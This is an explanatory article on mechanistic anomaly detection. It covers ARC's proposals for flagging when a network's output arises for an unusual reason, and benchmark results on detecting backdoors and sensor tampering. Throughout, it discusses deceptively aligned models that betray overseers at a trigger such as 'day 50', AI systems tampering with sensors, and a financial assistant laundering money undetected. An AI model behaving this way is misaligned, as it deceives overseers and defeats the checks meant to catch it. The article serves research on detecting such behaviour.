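ARC illustrates the problem using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. A "glider" is a pattern that travels diagonally. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25), another watches the cell at (75, 75), and a network learns to predict their readings. In the training set, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

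The readings are identical, so a detector that uses only them will miss the difference. A detector that uses the whole starting grid might detect an extra glider, but it might also flag one that never touches either sensor. A mechanistic detector should flag an input only if the network's prediction no longer depends on one glider passing both sensors.

A less artificial case arises when a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the correct information, or it may have it but portray the character as ignorant or dishonest. Given many stories in which the model lacks the information, a mechanistic detector should flag one in which the model has it, even if the stories look much alike.

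Backdoors make it easier to tell whether a method works, because whoever inserts one knows which inputs contain the trigger. In ARC's version, developers train f to do a normal task on D and to output large numbers on a separate set of inputs with the trigger. Given a new input with a large output, the task is to decide whether the trigger caused it. ARC expects this to be far easier than examining a model and deciding whether it has a backdoor, because the defender sees the attack. Requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor would make the test harder.

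*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a similar set-up. The defender receives a trained model and a trusted set but knows nothing about the training process or data. For each test input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms that also operate on the trusted set. The paper compares inputs using influence functions, which measure how much the model's results on two inputs depend on the same weights. Its detector is one of several that researchers have built without a heuristic explanation.

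### An algorithm for unlabelled reasons

If an explanation contained only good reasons, a detector could check whether the explanation covers x*. ARC doesn't expect to have such an explanation, because even if D contains no tampering, tampering may still have some small probability under the distribution that D came from. The best explanation of why diamonds appear on camera would then include tampering among its reasons, and none of them would be labelled as good or bad.

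The algorithm that Paul Christiano described for ARC in 2022 deals with this by being pessimistic:

1. Find an explanation π of why the diamond so often appears safe on D.
2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of this effect due to tampering and other bad reasons.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a version of π that keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the rest. Call it plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on D.
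4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find how much of the effect each plausibly good sub-explanation explains. The lowest figure is the input's score.

Nobody knows which reasons are good, but bad ones account for less than ε of the effect, so the good ones account for at least 1 − ε. The sub-explanation that contains exactly the good reasons is therefore among the plausibly good ones. It must explain at least as much of the new case as the lowest figure, so a high score means that good reasons explain much of the new case. A low score means that the diamond might appear safe for a bad reason, and the algorithm treats the case as if it does. When the owner uses the network to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, the owner rejects any plan with a low score.

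In the simplest case, the effect has N possible reasons, only one applies at a time, and they occur with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. A set of reasons is plausibly good if the probabilities of the reasons in it add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For example, suppose the diamond can appear on camera for three reasons. By day, the camera picks up ordinary light from the diamond, which accounts for 92% of the effect. At night it uses infrared light, which accounts for 7.9%. Somebody tampering with the camera accounts for the remaining 0.1%.

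With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.99. Only the set of all three reasons (1.000) and the set of the two harmless ones (0.999) do. Daylight and infrared are in both sets, so an input that depends on either scores 1. Tampering is missing from the second set, so an input that depends on it scores 0.

With ε = 0.1, a set needs to explain only 0.9, and daylight alone explains that much. The algorithm can leave out infrared as well as tampering, so it flags every night-time picture.

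| Why the diamond appears | Share of the effect | Score, ε = 0.0005 | Score, ε = 0.01 | Score, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Infrared | 0.079 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If ε is 0.0005, which is below the true share of tampering, no set can leave tampering out, so the algorithm treats it as normal. Any ε from 0.001 up to just under 0.079 gives the owner the right answer in all three cases.

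When only one reason applies at a time, the algorithm flags an input if its reason accounts for no more than ε of the effect on D. This catches every bad reason without false alarms only if each harmless reason is more common than all the bad ones combined. More complicated inputs can get intermediate scores. For example, with ε = 0.01, an input would score 0.5 if infrared and tampering were each responsible for half of the picture, because the set without tampering explains only the infrared half.

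Someone has to choose ε without knowing how common the bad reasons are. One way to choose it is to examine a random sample from D. By the 3/N rule, finding no tampering in 300 examples would give 95% confidence that tampering accounts for less than about 1% of the effect. This assumes that the examiners can recognise tampering. Justifying an ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many examples.

ARC gives an extreme example of a false alarm. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond appears safe because of a billion equally important mechanisms, each a different way in which objects can stay where they are. A new input depends on just one of them. The algorithm can ignore that mechanism and still explain 1 − ε of the effect, so it flags the input just as it would flag tampering. ARC calls errors of this kind mild and manageable, but in this example every ordinary input that depends on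 a single mechanism would set off the alarm, so the errors are manageable only if there is some way to fix them.

ARC suggests either making ε small enough, which requires a cleaner training set, or asking the AI for a range of plans instead of one, in which the reasons the diamond stays safe occur in about their usual proportions. A single plan that depends on a rare mechanism looks suspicious, but a large batch in which one plan in a billion depends on it would look like D. Neither remedy helps with a harmless reason that is entirely new, because the algorithm treats it just like tampering.

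### Why sub-explanations can't pick their cases

The algorithm fails if sub-explanations can be too specific. Suppose D contains 10,000 pictures of the diamond and someone proposes the sub-explanation "the camera picks up light from the diamond, except on input x*". If x* isn't in D, this sub-explanation explains everything in D and nothing about x*, so it is plausibly good and x* gets a score of 0. The same can be done for any other input outside D, so the algorithm would flag them all.

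ARC proposes that choosing a sub-explanation should resemble choosing terms from a sum. If the effect is the sum of three mechanisms, there are only 2³ = 8 ways to choose which to keep, and dropping a mechanism removes it from every input. Ignoring daylight on x* therefore means ignoring it throughout D, which leaves 92% of the effect unexplained. By contrast, a classifier that could label each of the 10,000 pictures as good or bad would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ options, many of which would leave out x* and still cover 99% of D.

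This makes the results sensitive to how finely the explanation divides the network's behaviour. Suppose someone splits the daylight mechanism into 1,000 equally common versions, one for each slightly different angle of the sun. Each version now accounts for 0.00092 of the effect, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm flags every daytime picture, even though the network has not changed.

Dividing an explanation too coarsely is also a problem. "The model does whatever serves its goals" would explain both a deceptive model's good behaviour in training and its later betrayal. A useful explanation has to include why honesty serves those goals during training, because that reason is what changes. Surprise accounting might discourage needless splitting, because each unnecessary detail adds to an explanation's total surprise. But nobody has shown that the explanation with the lowest total surprise would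 correctly separate good reasons from bad ones.

### The test with a heuristic estimator

The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues expresses the test in terms of a heuristic estimator G. Let M be a network and L(x, M(x)) its loss on x, a number that is low when the output is good. Training has made the average loss low on D. Now suppose we find a set of arguments Π for which

G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π), with x drawn from D,

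is also low. Without any arguments, G knows nothing about M's structure and should expect it to do as badly as a network with random weights. If Π brings the estimate down to roughly the true loss, then Π explains why M does well on D.

Next, take a new input x* on which M again has a low loss, and calculate

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).

If this estimate is also low, the reasons M succeeded on D apply to x*. If it is high, M succeeded on x* for some other reason, and the detector flags x*.

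Running the network already shows that the loss is low. The detector uses G to check whether the arguments in Π give any reason to expect this. G's estimate is based only on those arguments, so even its estimate of 2 × 2 doesn't have to be 4 unless one of them includes the multiplication.

Christiano and colleagues take an example from Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), in which a financial assistant buys stocks and moves money between bank accounts. Its loss is low on D because it makes good financial decisions, but low on x* because it launders money in a way that L doesn't detect. Arguments about good financial decisions give no reason to expect a low loss on x*, so G's estimate should stay high.

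*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also considers a circuit that can accept three numbers a, b and c either because b is at least as large as both a and c or because a equals c. One such circuit accepts if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. On random whole numbers from 1 to 100, it accepts about 34.3% of inputs, far more than if the two larger numbers were unrelated. Suppose we give G the argument that both comparisons return b whenever b is at least as large as a and c. This happens on 33.8% of inputs, so the argument explains nearly all of the acceptances.

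Given this argument, G should assign a probability of 1 to the circuit accepting (20, 90, 50). The argument doesn't apply to (90, 20, 90), so G would treat the two larger numbers as unrelated and assign a one or two percent chance to their being equal. The circuit still accepts, because a = c, so the detector flags the input. The circuit is working correctly, but it accepted this input for a different reason from the usual one.

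If Π also contained an argument about a = c, G would predict that the circuit accepts both inputs, and neither would be flagged. Tampering could go undetected in the same way if Π explained how tampering produces a good picture. The estimator version therefore still needs the pessimistic step from the 2022 algorithm. In the circuit, a = c with a smaller b accounts for about 1.4% of acceptances. With ε = 0.02, the sub-explanation without the a = c argument is plausibly good, and the detector flags (90, 20, 90), but with ε = 0.01 the algorithm cannot leave that argument out.

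A bad choice of Π can also make the test fail. If Π lists the loss on every example in D, G's estimate of the average will be exactly right, but the list gives no information about any other input, so the detector will flag everything new. Hand-picked arguments are also a danger. If an argument calculates all the positive terms of a sum but none of the negative ones, Christiano and colleagues leave open whether G should return the positive total or account for the selection.

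The 2024 paper suggests that an explanation could be, for example, a probability distribution over the network's activations. The distribution would be trained to be consistent from one layer to the next and to explain the behaviour in question well. A detector could then flag x* if x* produced activations that were very improbable under the distribution. Flagging improbable activations is, by itself, ordinary outlier detection applied to activations instead of inputs. It might flag an unusual activation that makes no difference to the output, for example when the network registers an odd shadow in a corner of the picture and then ignores it. Training the distribution to explain the behaviour is supposed to focus the detector on activations that affect the output.

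### Safe distillation

Safe distillation is a special case in which it is always clear whether an input is anomalous, unlike in the vault, where people may disagree about whether a diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. Developers have a slow model, S, which they trust to behave well even on unfamiliar inputs, and a fast model, F, which does the same task but which they don't trust. An input is anomalous if F answers it differently than S would.

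In principle, developers could find every anomaly by running S on every input, but then they would gain nothing from having F. They need a detector that takes about as long as F does. Christiano and colleagues propose to begin with arguments Π that explain why the two models agree on D, so that

G(E[‖F(x) − S(x)‖²] | Π), with x drawn from D,

is low. The expression inside the average is the squared distance between the two outputs. For a new input x*, G then estimates

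G(S(x*) | Π, the record of F's calculation on x*).

This is a prediction of what S would answer, based on F's activations and the reasons the two models normally agree. If those reasons still hold, the prediction will be close to F(x*). If they don't, the prediction may differ, and a large difference is grounds for an alarm. Developers could then run S on that one input to check whether the alarm was justified.

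For example, suppose both models add numbers, and F has a backdoor that makes it output 0 whenever the first number is 7,777. Π explains how F adds the digits and carries, and why this gives the same result as S's slower method. On the input 7,777 + 5, F's activations contain the correct sum, 7,782, but a later step replaces it with 0. G uses the digits and carries to predict that S would output 7,782. The mismatch reveals the backdoor, even though no example in D contained the trigger.

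This might work more generally. To agree with S on a wide range of inputs, F must have learned to work out the right answers, so its activations may contain a right answer even when its output is wrong. F might instead skip the honest calculation when it misbehaves, leaving G little basis for predicting S's answer, but the absence of a calculation expected under Π would itself be suspicious.

Finding Π could be much harder than this example suggests. Suppose S is a chess program that uses minimax, which considers every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. With about 30 legal moves in each position, even five moves by each player give roughly 600 trillion sequences. F is a neural network that looks at the board once and chooses a move. The two often agree, and the detector has to recognise when F plays badly on purpose.

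F's activations might respond to an exposed king, for example. Minimax has no corresponding step, because it tracks only positions and results. The two programs agree partly because players with exposed kings tend to lose. People can learn this from a large collection of games, but deducing it from the rules could require reasoning about an astronomical number of positions.

A heuristic explanation doesn't have to match the programs part by part, and it could use an estimate of how often exposed kings lose instead of a proof. But if that estimate comes from a collection of games, the explanation relies on new positions resembling old ones, an assumption ARC wanted to avoid.

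Language models could raise the same difficulty. S might write pages of reasoning, search the web and consult people before it answers, while F answers immediately. An explanation of why they agree might then have to include facts about what people publish on the web, which aren't in either model's weights. Having S makes it clear what the detector should flag, but may do little to help anyone build it. That looks easier if developers make F by compressing S's calculation, since parts of F might then still correspond to parts of S.

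## Can a harmful anomaly be told from a harmless novelty?

A detector that flags unusual reasons for an observation will also flag harmless ones. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault during training, but after deployment a robber turns up and the AI system stops him with a trap it has never used before. The diamond is safe, but the detector flags the case because the diamond appears on camera for a different reason than it did during training.

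### Three ways for the diamond to appear safe

Paul Christiano raised this objection himself in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal. He describes three chains of events that end with a diamond on camera:

- Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- Somebody tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
- Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

Christiano thinks his algorithm could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence, but it may also distinguish a clever defence from a day without robbers. If the training set contains only days without robbers, the detector may flag the defence as readily as the tampering, and an owner who rejects every flagged plan has no way to stop a robber. Christiano considers this much worse than false alarms about reasons that are rare but present in training. Adding more days without robbers won't help, because they contain no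 examples of defences.

He still thinks the approach is worth pursuing. An AI system could protect the diamond in ways no human understands without setting off the alarm, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. And if the worry is deceptive alignment, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people investigate.

That depends on how often a detector raises the alarm. In a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi gives the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and an AI system that builds its own swarm and shoots them down. Nobody at ARC disputed that a detector might flag this. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He doubts that the disagreement means much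 while nobody has a working algorithm. The online research outline *MAD Agenda* rejects any method that flags a large share of behaviour, because many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from those in training.

In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu split the problem in two. In the easier half, new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, so the detector can flag every mechanism that the trusted set didn't contain. Xu argued that with a million trusted examples, false alarms should occur on about one input in a million, since any more common mechanism would already have appeared. That is roughly right for any single mechanism, but the rates of many rare ones add up. If a network used a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples would cover at most a thousandth of them, and the detector would flag nearly every new input.

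Xu's estimate therefore depends on networks reusing a fairly small number of mechanisms, which he thinks they do. A network that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers than it has seen, and an AI journalist can report on an unprecedented coup much as it reports on everything else. He would want an alarm only if the journalist stopped describing what its cameras showed and began making things up.

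In the harder half of the problem, the inputs change after training, and counting examples no longer gives a limit on false alarms. ARC has two ideas for this case.

### Tracing two sensors back to one cause

Christiano proposes using more than one sensor, because he doesn't think the problem can be fixed with only a camera. "Nobody came" and "the diamond is safe" are both causes of the same picture, and nothing identifies the second as the one the owner cares about. If there is also a pressure plate under the diamond, then on a quiet day or after a successful defence, the diamond's being safe causes both the picture and the plate's reading. A robber who takes the diamond has to fake both. The owner can therefore trace the two readings back to their most recent common cause and treat that as "the diamond is safe".

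For example, suppose the owner takes the diamond out for cleaning in a tenth of the training cases, and both sensors always register correctly whether it is there. Each sensor then detects a diamond 90% of the time, and so do both together. If the readings were unrelated, both would detect one only 81% of the time. The difference of nine percentage points is the covariance between the readings. An explanation of this covariance must include a link from the diamond's presence to the agreement between the sensors.

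The sub-explanation algorithm looks for a version of the explanation that covers nearly all of the effect on the training set but as little as possible of it on the new input. The effect here is that both sensors detect a diamond. Christiano also requires this version to explain separately why the camera shows a diamond on the new input and why the plate registers one.

After a successful defence, any version that meets this condition also explains why the sensors agree. To explain the picture, it has to include the step from the trap to the diamond being safe. It already includes the step from the diamond being safe to the sensors agreeing, because otherwise it would fail on the training set. Together, these steps explain the agreement, so there is no alarm.

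With tampering, by contrast, a version of the explanation can include the steps from tampering to the picture and to the plate's reading, but leave out the step from tampering to their agreement. The training set can be explained without that last step. The agreement on the new input is then unexplained, so the detector flags the input.

This works only if an explanation treats the effect on each sensor separately from the agreement between the sensors. Covariance propagation does, because it keeps means and covariances separate. Christiano thought the idea looked plausible for such explanations, but in 2022 he put it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations would work in general.

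Detection also depends on the choice of sensors. A fake diamond of the right weight would cause both the picture and the plate's reading, just as the real one does, so these two sensors might not reveal it. Christiano uses two sensors only as the simplest case, and expects the real world to offer a much richer set of relationships for identifying the real diamond.

### Deleting half of the plan

ARC's other idea relies on the fact that sensor tampering is fragile, because if someone tampers with only some of the sensors, their readings contradict the others. To test a plan, the owner deletes some of its actions and runs the predictor on the rest.

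If the plan was to lock the door and the owner deletes that step, the robber takes the diamond and all the cameras show an empty pedestal. The outcome is bad, but the cameras agree. If the plan was to feed a false picture to each of two cameras and the owner deletes half of it, one camera shows a diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. It would count as a sign of tampering if any selection of the plan's actions made the cameras contradict each other. The nanobot defence should pass this test despite being new, because even with half the swarm removed, the cameras would agree on whether the diamond was still there.

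Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has four objections. To begin with, nobody has worked out how to do it, and he doesn't see what heuristic explanations would contribute. A tester could delete parts of a plan, or add noise to the AI system's activations, and look for contradictions without needing such an explanation. He supports such experiments but considers them a separate line of research.

He also points out that the number of possible selections doubles with every action in the plan, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. This worries him less, because a good search might find a revealing selection without trying them all.

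Delegation is a more serious difficulty. An AI system might hire a team to tamper with every camera. The cameras show the truth if the owner deletes the hiring from the plan and a complete fake if the owner keeps it, and neither result contains a contradiction. As Matolcsi understands ARC's answer, the owner would instead delete parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the team will tamper with the second camera. But the explanation of an honest plan also relies on facts, such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

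His last objection is that the robber, rather than the AI system, may tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI system protects the diamond and also guards every camera against him. If the owner deletes half of those actions, the robber tampers with half of the cameras, the pictures contradict each other, and the owner rejects an honest plan. This is awkward because the idea was meant to prevent false alarms about new defences. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution.

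Matolcsi says that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a version based on deleting parts of the explanation might make more sense than the one he criticises.

### Can a program always tell two mechanisms apart?

Besides noticing too many differences, a detector might miss the one that matters. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory to examine whether two different mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart in practice.

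The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a and works out the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

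Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, but the test gives the same result for both. Suppose someone knows primes only as "numbers that pass" and searches for one with an extra property that few primes have. The search may well return a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for plans that lead to good sensor readings could return one that tampers with the sensors, and there might be no efficient way to tell from the predictor that it does. Christiano describes this as an extremely weird situation, in which the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the sensor readings are accurate.

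A stronger test than Fermat's can distinguish primes from numbers like 561. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. But 67² is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found tests this good, and ARC sees no obvious way to get from the weak test to a strong one automatically.

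Christiano knew of no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient program could tell apart, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. If tampering can't be recognised efficiently, other ways of reading a network's internals won't solve the problem either. Developers would then have to use some further property of tampering, or make the sensors so hard to fake that protecting the diamond is easier than faking them.

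### Is a betrayal a new reason?

Deceptive alignment is a hard test because the model's goal never changes. As with the paperclip-maximizing video predictor, Christiano hopes that a betrayal would still change what makes the model's outputs vary.

Filan described to Xu a model that checks every day whether it is day 50. Until then it behaves well, and on day 50 it tries to take over. If training stops at day 40, the model has run the same check every day, so it isn't obvious that day 50 involves a new mechanism.

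Xu replied that any explanation of why the model behaves well in training has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm. But Xu admitted that flagging every change in something that was constant in training would cause too many false alarms. It would flag a harmless model trained entirely before 2024 the first time that date appeared in its input.

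A looser rule can let harmful behaviour pass as normal. Filan imagined an AI system in charge of an army, part of which rebels for the first time. To count the AI's response as normal, you would have to describe its usual reasoning in very general terms. But a model waiting for a chance to take over could also be described that generally as doing the same thing every day, including the day it tries. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

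Matolcsi similarly argues that a scheming model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, so its good behaviour and its betrayal have the same reason. He sees no reason to assume that "the usual reason" can be defined in a way that excludes the betrayal without also excluding many harmless novelties. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the trusted set already includes behaviour produced by the same mechanism as the betrayal.

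Xu's point about day 50 partly answers this, because a useful explanation has to include why good behaviour served the model's goals in training, and that reason no longer holds at the betrayal. But an honest model's success also depends on background facts, such as nobody having brought nanobots to the vault. ARC would need a rule, chosen before seeing the new inputs, for which of these facts may change without an alarm.

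With such a rule, researchers could test the disagreement directly. They could train models to misbehave under a hidden condition, build a detector from the trusted set alone, and try it on betrayals and on equally unfamiliar harmless situations. If the detector caught the betrayals and flagged almost none of the harmless cases, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's hope. If every setting strict enough to catch the betrayals also flagged most of the harmless cases, Matolcsi's doubts would look justified. Adding some unnoticed sabotage to the trusted set would test his other point. ARC does not yet have a general algorithm to test in this way.

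### Where the work stands at ARC

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to detect anomalies once it had explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), in which Mike Winer of ARC speaks only for himself, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plan. Winer thinks it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but he writes that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produce serious evidence for it. He can't begin to explain how it would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models get a low loss in the first place.

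Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is more hopeful in *Returning to ARC* (2026) but describes similar priorities. He still believes that explanations will let developers train models on the causes of what they observe as well as on the observations. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

In the comments on the post, ARC describes a way to avoid defining "the normal reason". Developers would ask an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but not for a new but honest defence, since an investigation would find nothing wrong. The question doesn't help if the model could fool the investigators too, as a good enough fake would in the vault. Developers would then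 have to refer to the diamond itself, not just the readings it causes. In a reply to one reader, ARC calls this part of the problem philosophically tangled and its ideas for solving it "far from a complete story".

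## How well do existing anomaly detectors work?

Researchers have built and tested anomaly detectors that use substitutes for a full heuristic explanation. Some use statistics of a network's activations. Others use attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to an output, or measure whether two inputs depend on the same weights. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about ARC's own proposal, but they show how much a defender can achieve without a full explanation.

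### The task and the score

Most tests involve a backdoor. A tester fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples) until it behaves normally on ordinary inputs and differently on inputs with a trigger. The detector receives the model and a trusted set of inputs without triggers, then scores each new input by how abnormal the model's processing of it looks. It succeeds if inputs with the trigger get higher scores than the rest.

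ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes this "dynamic" detection from "static" detection, in which a defender examines a model for a backdoor without any particular input. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a static defender who has to search for it faces 125 trillion possibilities. A dynamic defender doesn't have to search, because the trigger is already in the input and the model is responding to it. Dynamic detection can still be infeasible in the worst case, but the tests below don't involve backdoors of that kind.

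Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a cloud of normal points, allowing for the cloud's shape. If the trusted activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new activation vector x is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For example, suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for (2, 2) and about 8.9 for (2, −2), because in (2, −2) one activation is high while the other is low, which is unusual for this pair.

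The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Even an AUROC of 0.95 may not be good enough for rare anomalies. If both groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs catches only about half of the anomalous ones. If one input in every 10,000 is anomalous, that threshold produces about 200 false alarms for each anomaly caught.

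### Early tests

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond story into thousands of short computer programs. In each program, a vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber take turns acting. Three measurements then record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and the protector's code rewrites the other two measurements, so all three indicate that the diamond is still there.

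The trusted set has 5,000 programs made from simple actions that can't falsify the measurements. Another 20,000 programs include more complicated actions, and in 10% of them all three measurements are wrong in this way. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that predicts whether the diamond is really there, without using the correct answer for any of the 20,000 programs.

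A second dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. To make detection harder, the dataset includes stories in which the system makes a real profit by hacking or forgery. A detector that merely reacts to suspicious behaviour would flag these as tampering too, so the dataset tests part of the distinction between harmful anomalies and novelties that leave the measurements intact.

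Roger and colleagues report that their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets they built but fell short of the best achievable performance. They wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, so they did not test the techniques on a model that had learned to tamper.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained unusual behaviour into eight language models. They fine-tuned the models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, so that the models would answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition questions, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob just looks for words such as "not" and "never".

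The detector learns only from trusted examples, which are Alice's easy questions. At each layer, a probe (a simple classifier) predicts an answer from the activations. The detector combines the probes' outputs from all layers and calculates each new example's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples. The test is to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This is stricter than a test that mixes easy questions from both, because Alice's hard questions are also new to the detector and it must not flag them.

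The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was close to perfect on most of the datasets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob. It was weaker, at 0.69 to 0.90, on state capitals, science questions and book authorship, where the models had not learned this as well.

The probes also gave some reason to hope that latent knowledge can be elicited. The best type of probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard ones. The activations therefore still contained much of the information needed for the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

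### A harder version of Alice and Bob

Every trusted example in this experiment contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve others from each group. In a comparison using one detector, this change improved detection only on modular addition (adding and keeping the remainder after division). On the other datasets, detection was no better and often much worse.

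The team fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. The simplest features were the activations themselves. The team also used attributions, which estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced with its average. Attributions come closer than activations to explaining why the model gave its answer, because a head that is unusually active but has no effect on the answer gets an attribution near zero. Other features included how much such changes would mislead a probe, and how easily rephrasing the question changed the model's answer.

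One scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point lies in a much emptier region than its nearest neighbours do. Applied to activations, this second rule had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
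| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Some of the low scores aren't due to the detector. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the questions about hemispheres, science and sentences, so there was little for a detector to find. But it did learn this for populations and reviews, and the detector still scored close to chance. The science questions were also unbalanced, with over 99% of the right answers being "true" in the trusted set and over 99% being "false" in the test set. The team hadn't intended this, but kept the dataset to see how detectors handled the shift. None of the detectors they tried on Mistral scored above 0.65.

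Detectors sometimes caught anomalies with attributions that they missed with activations. On Mistral's questions about sentences, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attributions and 0.51 with activations. On reviews, attributions did worse, at 0.43 against 0.66, and simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't raise the average. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier progress report from the same group, had found that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. This is disappointing for anyone who expects detectors to improve when their features are closer to the reasons for an output, although attributions for single attention heads are still far from an explanation.

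Detectors did better when they could examine all the test questions together. The best method of this kind looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It raised the average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A defender could use it to search records for past anomalies, but not to stop the first dangerous output.

Johnston and colleagues found that the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like questions, relative to the overall spread, was a good predictor of how well detectors performed. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than a hundredth of the total variance, and few did badly when it was more than a tenth. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the two groups were closer together in Llama than in Mistral, which would explain why Llama's anomalies were harder to detect. It is hard to tell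 from two models whether this is a general trend in more capable models.

Alice's and Bob's methods often give the same answer, and detectors did about as well on those questions as on the others. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed. In this respect the results match the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the detectors could flag an anomaly even when the answer wasn't wrong.

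The detectors may not have needed an unusual process either. On modular addition, Mistral hardly learned to behave differently for Bob-like names, yet the local outlier factor separated those names from the others almost perfectly. It probably detected some trace of the names inside the model, whether or not that trace affected the answer.

The team concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

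### Comparing inputs through the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which three researchers at the University of Melbourne published in April 2026, has the strongest results so far on planted backdoors. It uses influence functions rather than activations. Statisticians developed these functions to measure how much each training example affects a fitted model, and the researchers use them to test whether any trusted examples can account for the model's answer to a new input.

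The method relies on making small changes to the weights. If two inputs use the same mechanism, damage to that mechanism should affect both. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the trusted and test inputs and record its answers.
2. Move the weights slightly. Each move combines random noise, a pull towards weights that do well on a separate set of clean examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
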